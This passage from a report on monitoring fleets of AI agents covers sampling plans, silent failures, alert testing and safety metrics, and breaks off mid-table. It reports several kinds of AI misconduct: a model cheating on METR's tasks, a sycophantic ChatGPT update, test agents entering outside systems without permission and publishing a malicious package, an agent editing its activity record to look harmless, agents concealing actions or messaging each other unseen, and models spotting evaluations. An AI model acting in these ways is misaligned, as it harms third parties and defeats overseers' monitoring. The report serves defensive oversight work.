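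They propose limiting the error relative to monitoring time. For example, a company might accept a false discovery rate of up to 5% in a report issued after 28 days on average. The limit is then 0.05 ÷ 28, or about 0.0018 a day, which implies that a healthy fleet runs for at least 560 days on average before its first false alarm. Their method allows the agents' results to depend on each other under certain conditions, which suits a fleet with a shared model.

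A simpler precaution is to test low-traffic agents less often. The contract-review agent has no new runs on six days out of seven, so a daily test mostly re-examines the same runs. The company could test these agents once a month, or after every ten new runs, and keep daily alerts for collapses and forbidden actions.

### Google's remedies for low traffic

Google recommends several ways of monitoring web services that receive few requests. They work for agents too, but some cost more.

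Artificial traffic, or synthetic tasks in the case of agents, is the only remedy that adds information while an agent is idle. Giving each of the 960 agents 150 test results every 28 days would take about 5,140 test runs a day, slightly more than their 5,000 real ones. Google also warns that successful tests can hide real failures. If the invoice agent passes 24 hourly tests and fails on all five real invoices, its overall failure rate is only 17% unless the company excludes the tests.

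Combining services adds no running cost, but it makes a single broken agent harder to detect. Suppose the company combines 20 similar agents, each with 10 graded runs a week.

| Fault | Watching each agent | Watching the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 agents fall from 95% to 90% | 15 weeks | Under a week |
| One agent falls from 95% to 50% | Half a week | More than three weeks |

Correcting for 20 separate tests lengthens the half week to a full week, which is still faster than watching the group. The company should test each agent separately and also watch the group. Google advises combining services that are likely to fail together, for example because they use the same database. Agents could be grouped by a shared model, prompt template or tool.

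A longer window collects more runs, but the oldest may come from what was effectively a different agent. In 15 weeks, the owner may have changed the prompt twice and the provider may have replaced the model. A repaired agent also still looks unreliable until its old failures leave the window. Counting only the runs since the latest change, up to the last 50, avoids mixing versions, but a new version then starts with no evidence.

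Google also suggests lowering the objective or making each failure less harmful. A lower objective means fewer alerts, but the people who rely on the agent have to accept more failures. Automatic retries make failures less harmful, but an agent that retries a payment may pay twice unless the payment system recognises duplicates. Saving the failed task for a clerk is safer, provided someone works through the queue.

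Google also says it may make sense to investigate every failure if each request is valuable and nobody will retry it. The company running the agents can go further and read every run of the rarest ones. At five minutes per run, reading the contract-review agent's 52 runs would take a little over four hours a year. Reading all 5,000 daily runs of the 960 agents would take more than 400 hours a day, so the company needs to read only a sample of runs for most of them.

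### A sampling plan with a minimum for each agent

In a smaller hypothetical fleet, 200 agents make 9,500 runs a week. Ten agents, or 5% of the fleet, make 855 runs each and together account for 90% of the total. The other 190 make five runs each, and 30 of those agents are in the high-risk tier. One full-time reviewer can read 480 runs a week.

Proportional sampling gives every run the same chance of review. The alternative is to review at least one run a week from each agent and every run from the 30 high-risk agents, then divide the remaining reviews among the busy agents.

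| Group | Runs a week, each | Reviews a week, each: proportional | Reviews a week, each: with a minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 busy agents | 855 | 43 | 17 |
| 30 quiet high-risk agents | 5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 160 other quiet agents | 5 | 0.25 | 1 |

With proportional sampling, about 147 of the 190 quiet agents get no review in a given week. Collecting the five reviews that usually reveal a fall to 50% takes about 20 weeks per agent. With the minimum, this takes one week for a high-risk agent and five weeks for the others.

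This means that collecting 150 reviews of a busy agent takes almost nine weeks instead of three and a half, but busy agents are also protected by model graders and complaints, which produce far more evidence about them. The estimate for the whole fleet also becomes less precise. If 95% of the busy agents' runs and 80% of the quiet agents' runs are good, the margin of error grows from about 2.2 to 3 percentage points.

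The reviewer also has to weight each reviewed run by the number of runs it represents. In the same example, that is about 50 for a busy agent, five for an ordinary quiet one and one for a high-risk quiet one. Without weighting, the 480 reviews would average about 85% good, although 93.5% of all runs are good, because nearly two thirds of the reviews cover quiet agents.

The company can shift review effort as results arrive. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stops testing a model on a task once the estimate is precise enough, and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) needed fewer samples when it chose each test based on the results so far. Both methods assume the model stays the same, but a live agent can change a week after its estimate became precise, so the company should move only the reviews above the minimum.

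Reviewers also need a rule for which alerts to read first. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) ranks detected failures by severity, using a method from safety-critical industries. In its test of 220 runs on artificial documents, the monitors that examined single runs produced many low-severity alerts. A reviewer who read alerts in order of arrival could spend the week on those and never reach a serious failure, such as a payment to the wrong supplier.

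## Failures that leave every check green

An agent can fail while every measurement of it looks normal. In a silent failure, an error occurs, but no sign of it reaches a person in a form they can act on. Reviewing more runs doesn't help if the records are wrong. *When Errors Become Narratives*, by the independent researcher Wei Wu, follows such failures in one system over eight weeks in spring 2026.

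The system is a personal assistant that runs on a single Mac and that its owner talks to through WhatsApp and Discord. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which write daily digests, and uses models from eight providers. Wu checked it with 4,286 unit tests, each covering a small piece of code, and 827 governance checks, which test whether the whole system follows written rules.

Wu included every incident that reached the live system, went unnoticed for a time while all automatic indicators were green, and ended in a full postmortem. These 22 incidents contained at least 28 separate silent failures. Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

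| Class | How the error escapes notice | Incidents | Silence | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment quirks | Correct code behaves differently on the live machine | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Hours to weeks | A messaging app folds long messages at an undocumented length |
| Wrong design assumptions | The code and its tests share a false assumption | 4 | Days | For five days, a program looked for the job list in the wrong places and ran without it |
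| Swallowed or diluted errors | Software drops an error or strips out its cause | 5 | Hours to days | A used-up free quota reached the owner as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | A model or script turns an error into plausible content | 4 | Hours to days | A digest announced a software release that never happened |
| Operational omissions and blind spots | Someone skips a step, or a diagnostic tool misleads | 8 | Up to 60 days | Backups to an external disk kept failing |

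Wu reports that the silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, although one incident is a nine-hour outage. Faults in deployment, the operating system or the monitoring lasted longest because no tests ran there, while faults in the code itself were found quickly.

### From a malformed character to an industry analysis

Wu breaks down nearly every incident into a trigger that starts the failure, an amplifier that spreads it, and a concealer that hides it. Fixing only the trigger achieves little, because another malformed input will always arrive from outside.

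One nightly job uses model calls to extract interesting points from about 290 notes, then makes another call to look for connections between those points. One night, text scraped from a website contained a malformed character that interrupted the program while it was writing a request. The server therefore received only part of the request and returned error 400, "Bad JSON".

A logging mistake amplified the failure. The first step printed its error messages to the same output channel as its results, and the calling script saved everything on that channel as extracted points. The second step received a list of error messages and an instruction to find a pattern in them. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models.) Wu's system had no evidence of a crisis, but the analysis arrived as a routine digest in fluent prose,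 which concealed the error.

The most important repair was adding `>&2` to the logging command, which sends error messages to a separate channel so the script can't mistake them for results. Wu also changed the prompts to tell the model not to invent information, but treats these instructions as the last line of defence.

Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible". In another case, the software stored a system alert in the chat history. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the assistant told the owner to give a system program full disk access. Such failures can also happen without a model. When the model call for a weekly review failed, a simple script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it.

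### Thirteen hours without a reply

After handling an alert, the assistant recorded in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md` that the task was complete. This triggered the failure because OpenClaw, the open-source software the assistant ran on, reserved that file for its periodic prompts to the agent. If the file had any content, OpenClaw instructed the model to reply with a fixed code whenever nothing needed attention.

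This instruction amplified the failure because it also applied to ordinary conversation, so for 13 hours the model answered every message from the owner with the code. The gateway, the program that passes messages to WhatsApp and Discord, concealed the failure by removing the code, which left nothing to send.

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation supports the last step. It states that the software drops a message containing only this code, which the documentation now describes as a legacy form. Wu's repair stops the assistant's file tools from writing to reserved files.

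A chart of model replies would have looked healthy because the model answered every message. The company with 1,000 agents could catch this kind of failure by comparing the number of messages its support agent receives with the number of replies customers receive.

### A registered job that never ran

Wu's system also had a new daily analysis job that was tested, registered and deployed, but nobody had added it to the crontab, the file that sets when each job starts. That omission was the trigger. The amplifier was a design that relied solely on a person remembering to keep the registry and the crontab in agreement, so any new job could go missing in the same way.

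Three gaps hid the problem. A check before release looked for only one of two possible warnings. The program that installs the crontab ignored its own error code and could show a green tick after the computer had rejected the change. Finally, a job that never starts leaves no log to search for errors.

The remedy is a program that compares the declared state with the running state. It reads the registry and the actual crontab and reports every difference. The company can check its agents' schedules, model settings and fallback lists this way, just as it compares its inventory with the agents it finds running. A matching schedule shows only that a job should start, so the program also needs to check when the job last succeeded.

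Wu's version also corrected the differences. This caused three incidents, including one in which it repeatedly added a duplicate entry to the crontab. Wu then adopted the rule that an audit may report a difference but never change the system. A person or a separate program should make the correction.

The comparison also can't find a job that is missing from both lists. In an October follow-up study, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) reports that a weekly monitor of software upgrades had existed only in documents for four months.

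### Checks that executed nothing

The program that ran the 827 governance checks read the code of each check from a named field in a settings file. For 67 checks, about 8% of the total, the code was in a field with a different name. For months, the program found nothing to execute for these checks, encountered no error and recorded a pass. Because of another fault, the program also left crashed checks out of its summary, so it could report that every rule held when some checks had not worked.

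Wu discovered the 67 empty checks by deliberately breaking a rule that a new check was supposed to protect and seeing the check still pass. A check can pass because the system is healthy or because the check doesn't work, and the only way to tell which is to cause the fault it should catch. O'Reilly's *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability engineering, opens with the same advice: "If you haven't tried it, assume it's broken."

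For the company's agents, such tests might look like this:

| Alert | Deliberate fault | The test passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoices are waiting | Stop a test copy of the invoice agent and send it an invoice | The engineer on duty gets a message within about an hour |
| Too many bad runs | Give the test copy an expired password | The failure share rises and the alert names the right agent |
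| Error text in a digest | Put a server's error page among the inputs of a test digest | The job stops or the alert fires |
| A missing job | Register a test job without scheduling it | The comparison lists the job |

The alert should be quiet before the fault, fire during it and clear after the repair. Wu also reverses the test by switching off the check and confirming that the fault now gets through. If the fault is still caught, a different check was catching it.

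A test of an alert has to cause the fault in the real program or a faithful copy. Wu describes a critical alert for a complete loss of the language model that searched the logs for a phrase the monitored program had never written. The alert's unit test passed anyway, because the test supplied the phrase itself. Test records also need a label, as synthetic tasks do, so that they aren't mistaken for real failures. In Wu's system, automated tests added invented failures to the live quality history about three times a day for around two months.

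Testing every rule by hand takes too long for a large fleet. If 1,000 agents have four alert rules each and a test takes ten minutes, one round takes about 667 hours. The company could instead test each shared template thoroughly and have a program send one labelled batch of failed runs through each agent's own rules. The automated check would catch a misspelt agent name.

Software exists for testing alert rules with deliberate faults, but there is little evidence of how well it works. *Validating Alerts in Cloud-Native Observability* (2025) extends the tool OXN so that engineers can compare alert rules under the same fault. The tool can calculate how many alerts were correct and how many faults the rules caught. The paper reports neither figure, because both depend on arbitrary decisions about what counts as detecting a fault.

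### Alarms that fail along with the system

Wu's watchdog, a script that monitored other jobs, was down for seven days. An invalid character in some text had crashed a standard tool the script used. The script was supposed to raise an alarm if it failed, but the old command shell on the Mac didn't pass errors inside functions to the alarm code. No other program was monitoring the watchdog.

In another incident, the assistant's gateway was down for nine hours and three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked both message channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A program that was supposed to keep the gateway running wrote a warning to a log but alerted nobody. A restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway worked. Wu concluded that an alarm must not depend on the system whose failure it reports.

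A second alarm route helps much less if it shares a part with the first. If two routes each lose 1% of alerts independently, both lose the same alert 0.01% of the time. If both also pass through the same filter, which wrongly blocks 1% of alerts, the company misses about 1.01%, roughly 100 times as many, and adding more routes through that filter can't bring the rate below 1%.

An engineer can find such shared parts by listing everything an alert needs to reach a phone, such as the computer, the network, the login and any filters. The final test is to switch off a test gateway and check that the alert arrives. An outside service that raises an alarm when a regular signal stops, as described for silent agents, also detects when the whole monitoring system is down.

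Wu's own system doesn't fully follow this rule. The October study acknowledges that the automated observer and its watchdog run on the same computer as the assistant, so all three stop when that computer sleeps.

### Blocked tools that report nothing

The longest silent failure in the first study was in a backup. For 60 days, the Mac blocked scheduled jobs from writing to an external disk. Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including a faulty disk format and a loose connection.

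The diagnostic tools ran under the same restrictions as the backup job. When the Mac blocked them, they returned empty output, which Wu's scripts recorded as normal. The operating system's log finally showed that the system had denied access. Wu's tools now record error messages separately and mark a blocked attempt as blocked.

Every check needs at least three possible results: no fault found, fault found, and unable to check. For example, suppose a program counts the invoices waiting in a mailbox. If its login expires and it returns zero, a broken invoice agent appears to have no work to do. An engineer can test for this by removing the program's access and confirming that it reports the lost access instead of an empty mailbox.

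### Who noticed the failures

People found roughly 70% of the failures in *When Errors Become Narratives* by reading what the assistant had sent them and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had never arrived. Unit tests found almost none, but this is partly because Wu chose silent failures, which exclude faults that a test caught in time.

Wu set aside half an hour a week for this reading, during which nobody may write code. The reader looks for unnecessary alerts, late messages, thin content and poor answers. With about 40 jobs, half an hour allows 45 seconds per job, and at that rate a fleet of 1,000 agents would take 12.5 hours a week. The reader should open the message as the customer received it, because a record of the model's output would have shown a reply to every message during the 13 hours of silence.

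Wu also audited the governance checks against the first 15 incidents. The checks in place before each incident would have fully caught none of them and given a partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of fault. The checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. Wu concludes that audits prevent repeat failures but don't predict new ones.

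The 0 out of 15 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A fault that the checks caught before it went silent would not be among the 15, so a result near zero was almost certain. The 13 out of 15 is a judgment by the people who wrote the new checks, not a count of failures that those checks later stopped.

Wu provides some direct evidence on whether faults recur after they are repaired. Wu repaired a missing line in one script, and two days later an automated tool spread the same mistake to eight others. As of June, no fault had recurred after Wu set up a program to search all the code for it, but some of those programs had been running for only a few weeks.

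The study covers one system on one computer, and the system's operators classified the incidents without independent annotators. Anthropic's Claude helped Wu build the system, write the postmortems and draft the paper. The postmortems are public, so others can check the counts. The mechanisms probably occur in other systems, since none needs unusual software. The percentages may not carry over, because an owner who reads every digest closely will find more faults than a customer who skims them.

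### Gray failure in cloud systems

Engineers knew of similar failures before they had AI agents. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, defines a gray failure as one in which at least one user of a system detects a problem that the system's own monitor does not.

| | Monitor reports no fault | Monitor reports a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
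| User has no problem | Healthy, or a fault too small to notice | Early warning or false alarm |
| User has a problem | Gray failure | Ordinary failure, so repair can begin |

In one case, virtual machines (simulated computers that Azure rents out) lost their network connections. The monitor still received their heartbeats, because these took a local route that didn't use the broken network. Nothing triggered a repair until a customer complained. Faults like this often grow until the system goes down, and the monitor detects them only then.

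Huang and colleagues believe, from their experience at Azure, that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they give no count. Seven years later, *Gray Failure* (Li and Huang, 2024) presented further cases from Azure.

Spare components can make gray failures more common. Monitoring software usually removes a crashed component from service, but one that silently drops some of its data keeps receiving work. If a request makes m calls, each through one of n interchangeable components chosen at random, the chance that it reaches a particular faulty one is:

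1 − ((n − 1) ÷ n)^m

If a request makes ten calls, each to one of four components chosen at random, it has a 94% chance of reaching any given component. With eight components the chance falls to 74%, but twice as many components can become faulty. If such faults are rare and equally likely in each component, the overall share of requests affected rises by about 56%. An agent that makes many tool calls through a group of identical gateways has the same problem.

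Huang and colleagues recommend using several kinds of health measurement instead of a single heartbeat, and sending test requests that imitate users' actions. They also suggest combining observations from many components in a layer outside the main system, which resembles Wu's rule about alarms. A later system, Panorama, implements the idea of combining observations, according to NC State's *Harnessing System Observability for Modeling and Detecting Gray Failures*.

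The fabricated analysis doesn't quite fit their definition. The monitor detected no fault, and at first the reader didn't notice one either, so the incident would fall in the healthy cell of the table. Measuring what users notice works for a lost connection, but it can miss a false report that users believe.

### Silent failures between the agent and the model

Some silent failures arise in the software that carries requests to the model. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes five failures in gateways that work with several model providers, and classifies them by where they arise and whether ordinary monitoring detects them. Monitoring detects three, including a wave of simultaneous retries that overwhelms a provider, but misses the other two, which return a success code.

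The first silent failure mixed up conversations. A program read conversation histories from a shared store, waited for the model and then wrote the result back. While it waited, other conversations could change the same data. Context survived a switch between providers almost every time with five simultaneous conversations, but only about 28% of the time with 100. Every request still returned a success code, and the failure was noticed only because replies were being scored for consistency with earlier turns.

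In the second case, a gateway gave two simultaneous tool calls the same number. The receiving program joined their arguments into one unreadable instruction and saved it. An error appeared only in the next turn, where it looked like a network problem.

Pandey and Singh argue that the most severe failures are silent, but five examples are too few to establish that. They found one of the two silent failures in their own test software, which they had designed to stress this kind of shared state. Their category for model behaviour is empty because no report they examined traced such a failure to a specific cause. The fabrications Wu describes might not belong in that category, since the model was completing whatever text the software gave it.

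In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classifies a broader set of incidents and finds that 53% of 36 public ones were silent. The set includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999 and used no language model. None of these collections shows what share of all agent failures is silent, because they can't include failures nobody has found.

Bajaj's distinction between two kinds of blindness is more useful to an operator. In the first, the available data could reveal the fault, but nobody has set up the check, as with the messages that got no reply. In the second, the system's own data can't reveal the fault, so the company needs outside evidence, such as confirmation from someone who knows whether the reported crisis is real.

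### An automated reader

In the October study, Wu tried to automate part of the owner's reading. Each morning, an observer program scans the assistant's output with five fixed rules based on past incidents. One rule looks for error codes in a digest, and another for phrases from earlier fabrications. If a rule fires, a model grader reads the text and must support its verdict with exact quotations. The program discards any quotation that isn't in the text.

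By then Wu had 24 labelled incidents. In 16 of them, the fault left nothing in the text that users receive, so a program that reads this text could not have found it. Such a program could have detected three of the others fully and five partly. Wu tested the fixed rules on 14 sample texts and then ran the observer on the live system.

| Test | Result | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known fabrication patterns | 6 of 6 caught | Wu wrote the rules from these incidents |
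| Legitimate texts | 0 of 4 flagged | A true false-alarm rate of up to 53% is compatible with this at 95% confidence |
| New fabrication patterns | 0 of 4 caught | Wu chose cases that no rule was designed to catch |
| Live use, with verdicts affecting quality scores | No verdicts in 12 days | Precision is undefined |

By default, the model grader reads a text only after a rule has fired, so it can't catch new patterns that the rules miss.

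Precision is the share of a detector's verdicts that are correct:

precision = correct verdicts ÷ (correct verdicts + false verdicts)

If a detector raises ten verdicts and eight are correct, its precision is 80%. If it raises none, its precision is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Reporting 100% because there were no false alarms would be wrong, since a detector that is switched off would get the same score. Correcting for the grader's errors, as is done for answer quality, doesn't help because there are no verdicts to correct.

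Wu had fixed the rules of analysis before looking at the live data and had promised not to present a quiet period as a success. Judging from the 12 days, the chance of a false alarm on any one day is probably below 22%, if days are independent. But that period doesn't show whether the observer would notice a new fabrication. An operator could test that by regularly planting invented digests written by someone other than the author of the rules.

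The history recorded 56 more entries without a verdict by 5 October, but faults occurred in that time. In August, the owner noticed that a digest contained a made-up source-reliability label and rated a social-media source too highly. The five rules had not caught either mistake. Wu added a sixth rule the same day.

The observer also had ten silent failures during the study. It once read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete text and reported that the text had been cut off. On the day Wu switched it to live scoring, it reported that its verdicts affected the quality scores, but the program added the verdicts too late to change anything. It also twice reported that a working mechanism was failing. People found these faults mainly by auditing the observer's code and reading its reports critically. An earlier draft of the study counted only eight failures, and an eleventh was found in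 September.

Also in September, Wu found a failure that had lasted about five months, much longer than the 60 days in the first study. Two jobs had been saving notes without their content. The program that wrote the notes reported success each time, and 327 empty notes entered the assistant's knowledge base. Wu noticed only when an unrelated question produced a count of zero. The failure probably began around late April, so it was likely already running while Wu was collecting incidents for the first study.

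## Which metrics reveal safety-relevant faults

A check can work as intended and still miss safety-relevant faults. A safety-relevant fault is behaviour that can harm people or systems, or that exceeds the agent's authority, whether or not the task succeeds. Suppose the invoice agent may schedule payments only up to €5,000 but pays a genuine invoice for €8,000. The supplier gets the right amount and the accounts balance, so the run counts as good even though the agent exceeded its limit.

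Such faults are also rare, so they barely affect a percentage. If one run in 10,000 includes an unauthorised payment, the share of good runs falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The fault is easier to see in a count of unauthorised payments, which rises from zero to one.

### Four conditions for a safety metric

A metric is useful for finding a particular fault if it meets four conditions:

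1. It moves when the fault occurs.
2. It stays still otherwise.
3. It moves early enough for someone to act.
4. The fault can't improve it.

The third condition depends on how fast the company responds. An hour's warning is enough for an engineer on duty but not for a team that reads its alerts every Monday. The fourth is easy to overlook. A fault can improve some metrics. For example, an agent that copies an answer instead of working it out may finish sooner, cost less and make fewer errors.

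The table applies these conditions to eleven common metrics. Each judgement is marked M if someone has measured it, I if it comes from a reported incident and R if it is based on reasoning alone. A particular fault may not fit these judgements.

| Metric | Moves with the fault | Still otherwise | Early enough | Fault can't improve it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task success | Often not (M) | No (R) | No (R) | No (M) |
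| Error rate | Sometimes (I) | No (R) | Sometimes (I) | No (R) |
| Latency | Sometimes (R) | No (R) | Sometimes (R) | No (R) |
| Cost | Sometimes (M) | No (R) | Sometimes (R) | No (R) |
| Refusals | Sometimes (R) | No (I) | Yes (R) | No (R) |
| Fallbacks | Sometimes (R) | No (I) | Yes (R) | No (R) |
| Blocked actions | Yes, if a control covers the action (I) | Partly (R) | Yes (I) | No (R) |
| Actions outside authorised scope | Yes, if the scope is precise (I) | Mostly (R) | Sometimes (I) | Only if the agent can't edit the log (I) |
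| Contact with unlisted destinations | Yes, if the agent leaves its approved systems (I) | Partly (R) | Often (I) | Mostly (R) |
| Human overrides | Sometimes (I) | No (R) | Only if a person approves first (R) | No (R) |
| User complaints | Often not (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) |

Counts of blocked actions, actions outside the authorised scope and connections to unlisted destinations reveal safety-relevant faults best. Each metric counts a specific event, so a single fault is visible. Somebody has to define these events in advance, for example by listing the destinations an agent may contact. The invoice agent needs to contact only its mailbox, the payment system and its model provider, so an engineer should investigate a connection to anything else.

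All three metrics still have gaps. The count of blocked actions falls if the agent finds a route that no control covers. The destination count misses an agent that misuses a system it is allowed to reach, such as the payment system. The scope count is only as reliable as its log. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. The list includes only cases that came to light, so 25 in 44 is not a rate for agents in general, but these cases are a good reason to keep the log where the agent can't write to it.

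Cost can sometimes reveal a safety-relevant fault. In one set of tests, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join unauthorised exchanges with other agents when they were allowed more reasoning. But a long, expensive run usually has a harmless explanation, such as a hard task. Refusals and fallbacks can rise when somebody tries to misuse an agent, but they also change whenever the provider adjusts its classifiers.

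### Success that rises with the fault

In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours. The horizon is not how long the model can run, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

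METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
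| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The same runs give a horizon at least 24 times as long if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Even the lowest depends on detecting cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

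A company could see the same effect after an upgrade. Suppose its coding agent passes 92% of tasks, but only 85% when runs that broke a rule count as failures. With a new model, the figures are 95% and 80%. The usual success chart shows a three-point improvement, but the share of all runs that passed by breaking a rule has grown from 7% to 15%. The gap between the two figures is therefore a safety metric, and charting both takes little extra work once somebody is checking for violations.

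A fall in observed misbehavior is harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if later models show much less misbehavior, since they may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

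### Users who liked a harmful update

User ratings can also rise when a model develops a fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic (eager to please). Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI considers this a safety concern because some people rely on ChatGPT emotionally or for mental health advice.

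Before the release, OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response.

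OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The ratings were also a poor check because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as an additional reward in training the update and as a measure in its A/B tests. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on tests that measure approval. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, combined with several other changes, had weakened the signal that previously limited sycophancy.

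ChatGPT was answering questions here, not acting as an agent, but the company's support agent could have the same problem. If it starts granting refunds that the rules forbid, customer satisfaction will probably rise and complaints fall. Since the rollback, OpenAI has said it will block a release over testers' concerns even when the A/B results are good. One case can't show how often such concerns are justified, so a company that adopts this rule should also record which concerns turn out to be false alarms.

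### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The three cases below happened in tests, not in customers' deployments.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal | Anthropic's evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests | An internal OpenAI test that involved looking up statistics | Cybersecurity tests with an outside partner |
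| When it happened | 11–13 July | June | From April |
| When the developer found it | 19–20 July | August | 23–24 July |
| Approximate delay | 8 days | 2 months | 3 months for the earliest |
| Signal | An alert about unusual use of credentials | A review of past activity | A review of stored transcripts |
| Had the affected organisation noticed? | Yes | No | No, at the two that Anthropic had reached |

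OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for answers to their test tasks. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of its role. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure. Its investigators connected this activity to the intrusion the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

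ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI found the agent's activity while searching for misaligned behaviour, or behaviour its developers did not intend. The agent had viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but no patient data. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, and said it had spent the time since August validating and investigating the facts. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's inquiry will examine why government systems did not detect the breach.

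Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler failure. A misconfiguration had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the model was told they were not. Anthropic began to review old transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure, even though its records had contained evidence of the earliest intrusions since April.

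In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the model published a malicious package in a public software package registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The registry's security software automatically removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic didn't learn of the incident until its July review. A company can shorten such delays by giving its agents' accounts a contact address that somebody reads.

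Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute declared a security incident after its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. An agent had been trying to get code accepted into a project, but the human maintainer rejected it. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A metric based on the agent's own account would then have improved, but the agent did not control the traffic record.

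People outside the company that runs the agents sometimes notice faults first. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a little-used German programming wiki for about two months. The site's moderators were deleting pages in June, and independent researchers later counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. Even a crude count of writes to unlisted websites could have detected activity on that scale.

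These delays probably make detection look faster than it is, because a fault that nobody has found yet has no end date to include.

### One fault in 10,000 runs

Suppose that one run in 10,000 has a safety-relevant fault. A detector flags 90% of faulty runs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). About 99% of its alerts will be false because harmless runs so greatly outnumber faulty ones.

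| In 10,000 runs | Number | Expected alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty | 1 | 0.9 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 100 |

Only 0.9 of about 100.9 alerts is real, or about one in 112. In general:

share of alerts that are real = sensitivity × fault rate ÷ (sensitivity × fault rate + false-positive rate × (1 − fault rate))

At 50,000 runs a day, the company would get about 504 alerts a day, of which four or five would be real. Reading them at five minutes each would take 42 hours. Raising sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, because still fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would make almost half of them real.

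Anthropic's review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from the same test scenario, so the number could easily have been quite different. Anthropic had also asked the model to attack something in these tests, so the rate doesn't apply to an invoice agent. On these runs, the detector in the example would raise about 1,410 false alarms and five or six real ones. Anthropic nevertheless identified all three incidents within two days, probably because it was looking for one specific sign, internet access from environments that should have had none.

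A company can measure its detector's sensitivity by planting faults in a test environment. If the detector catches 90 of 100 planted faults, its sensitivity to faults of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. Relying on real faults is impractical because the detector misses only one fault in every 100,000 runs, and finding it by reading unflagged transcripts would take about 8,250 hours at five minutes per transcript.

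Real faults may be harder to catch than planted ones. Rao and colleagues note that some models can tell when someone is evaluating them, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Both planted faults and synthetic tasks should therefore look like ordinary work to the agent.

### What a second signal changes

Adding a second detector helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose both have 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. Both flag a faulty run with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and a harmless one with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. For the company's 50,000 daily runs, five of them faulty, the results are:

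| Alert when | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share real | Faults missed a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
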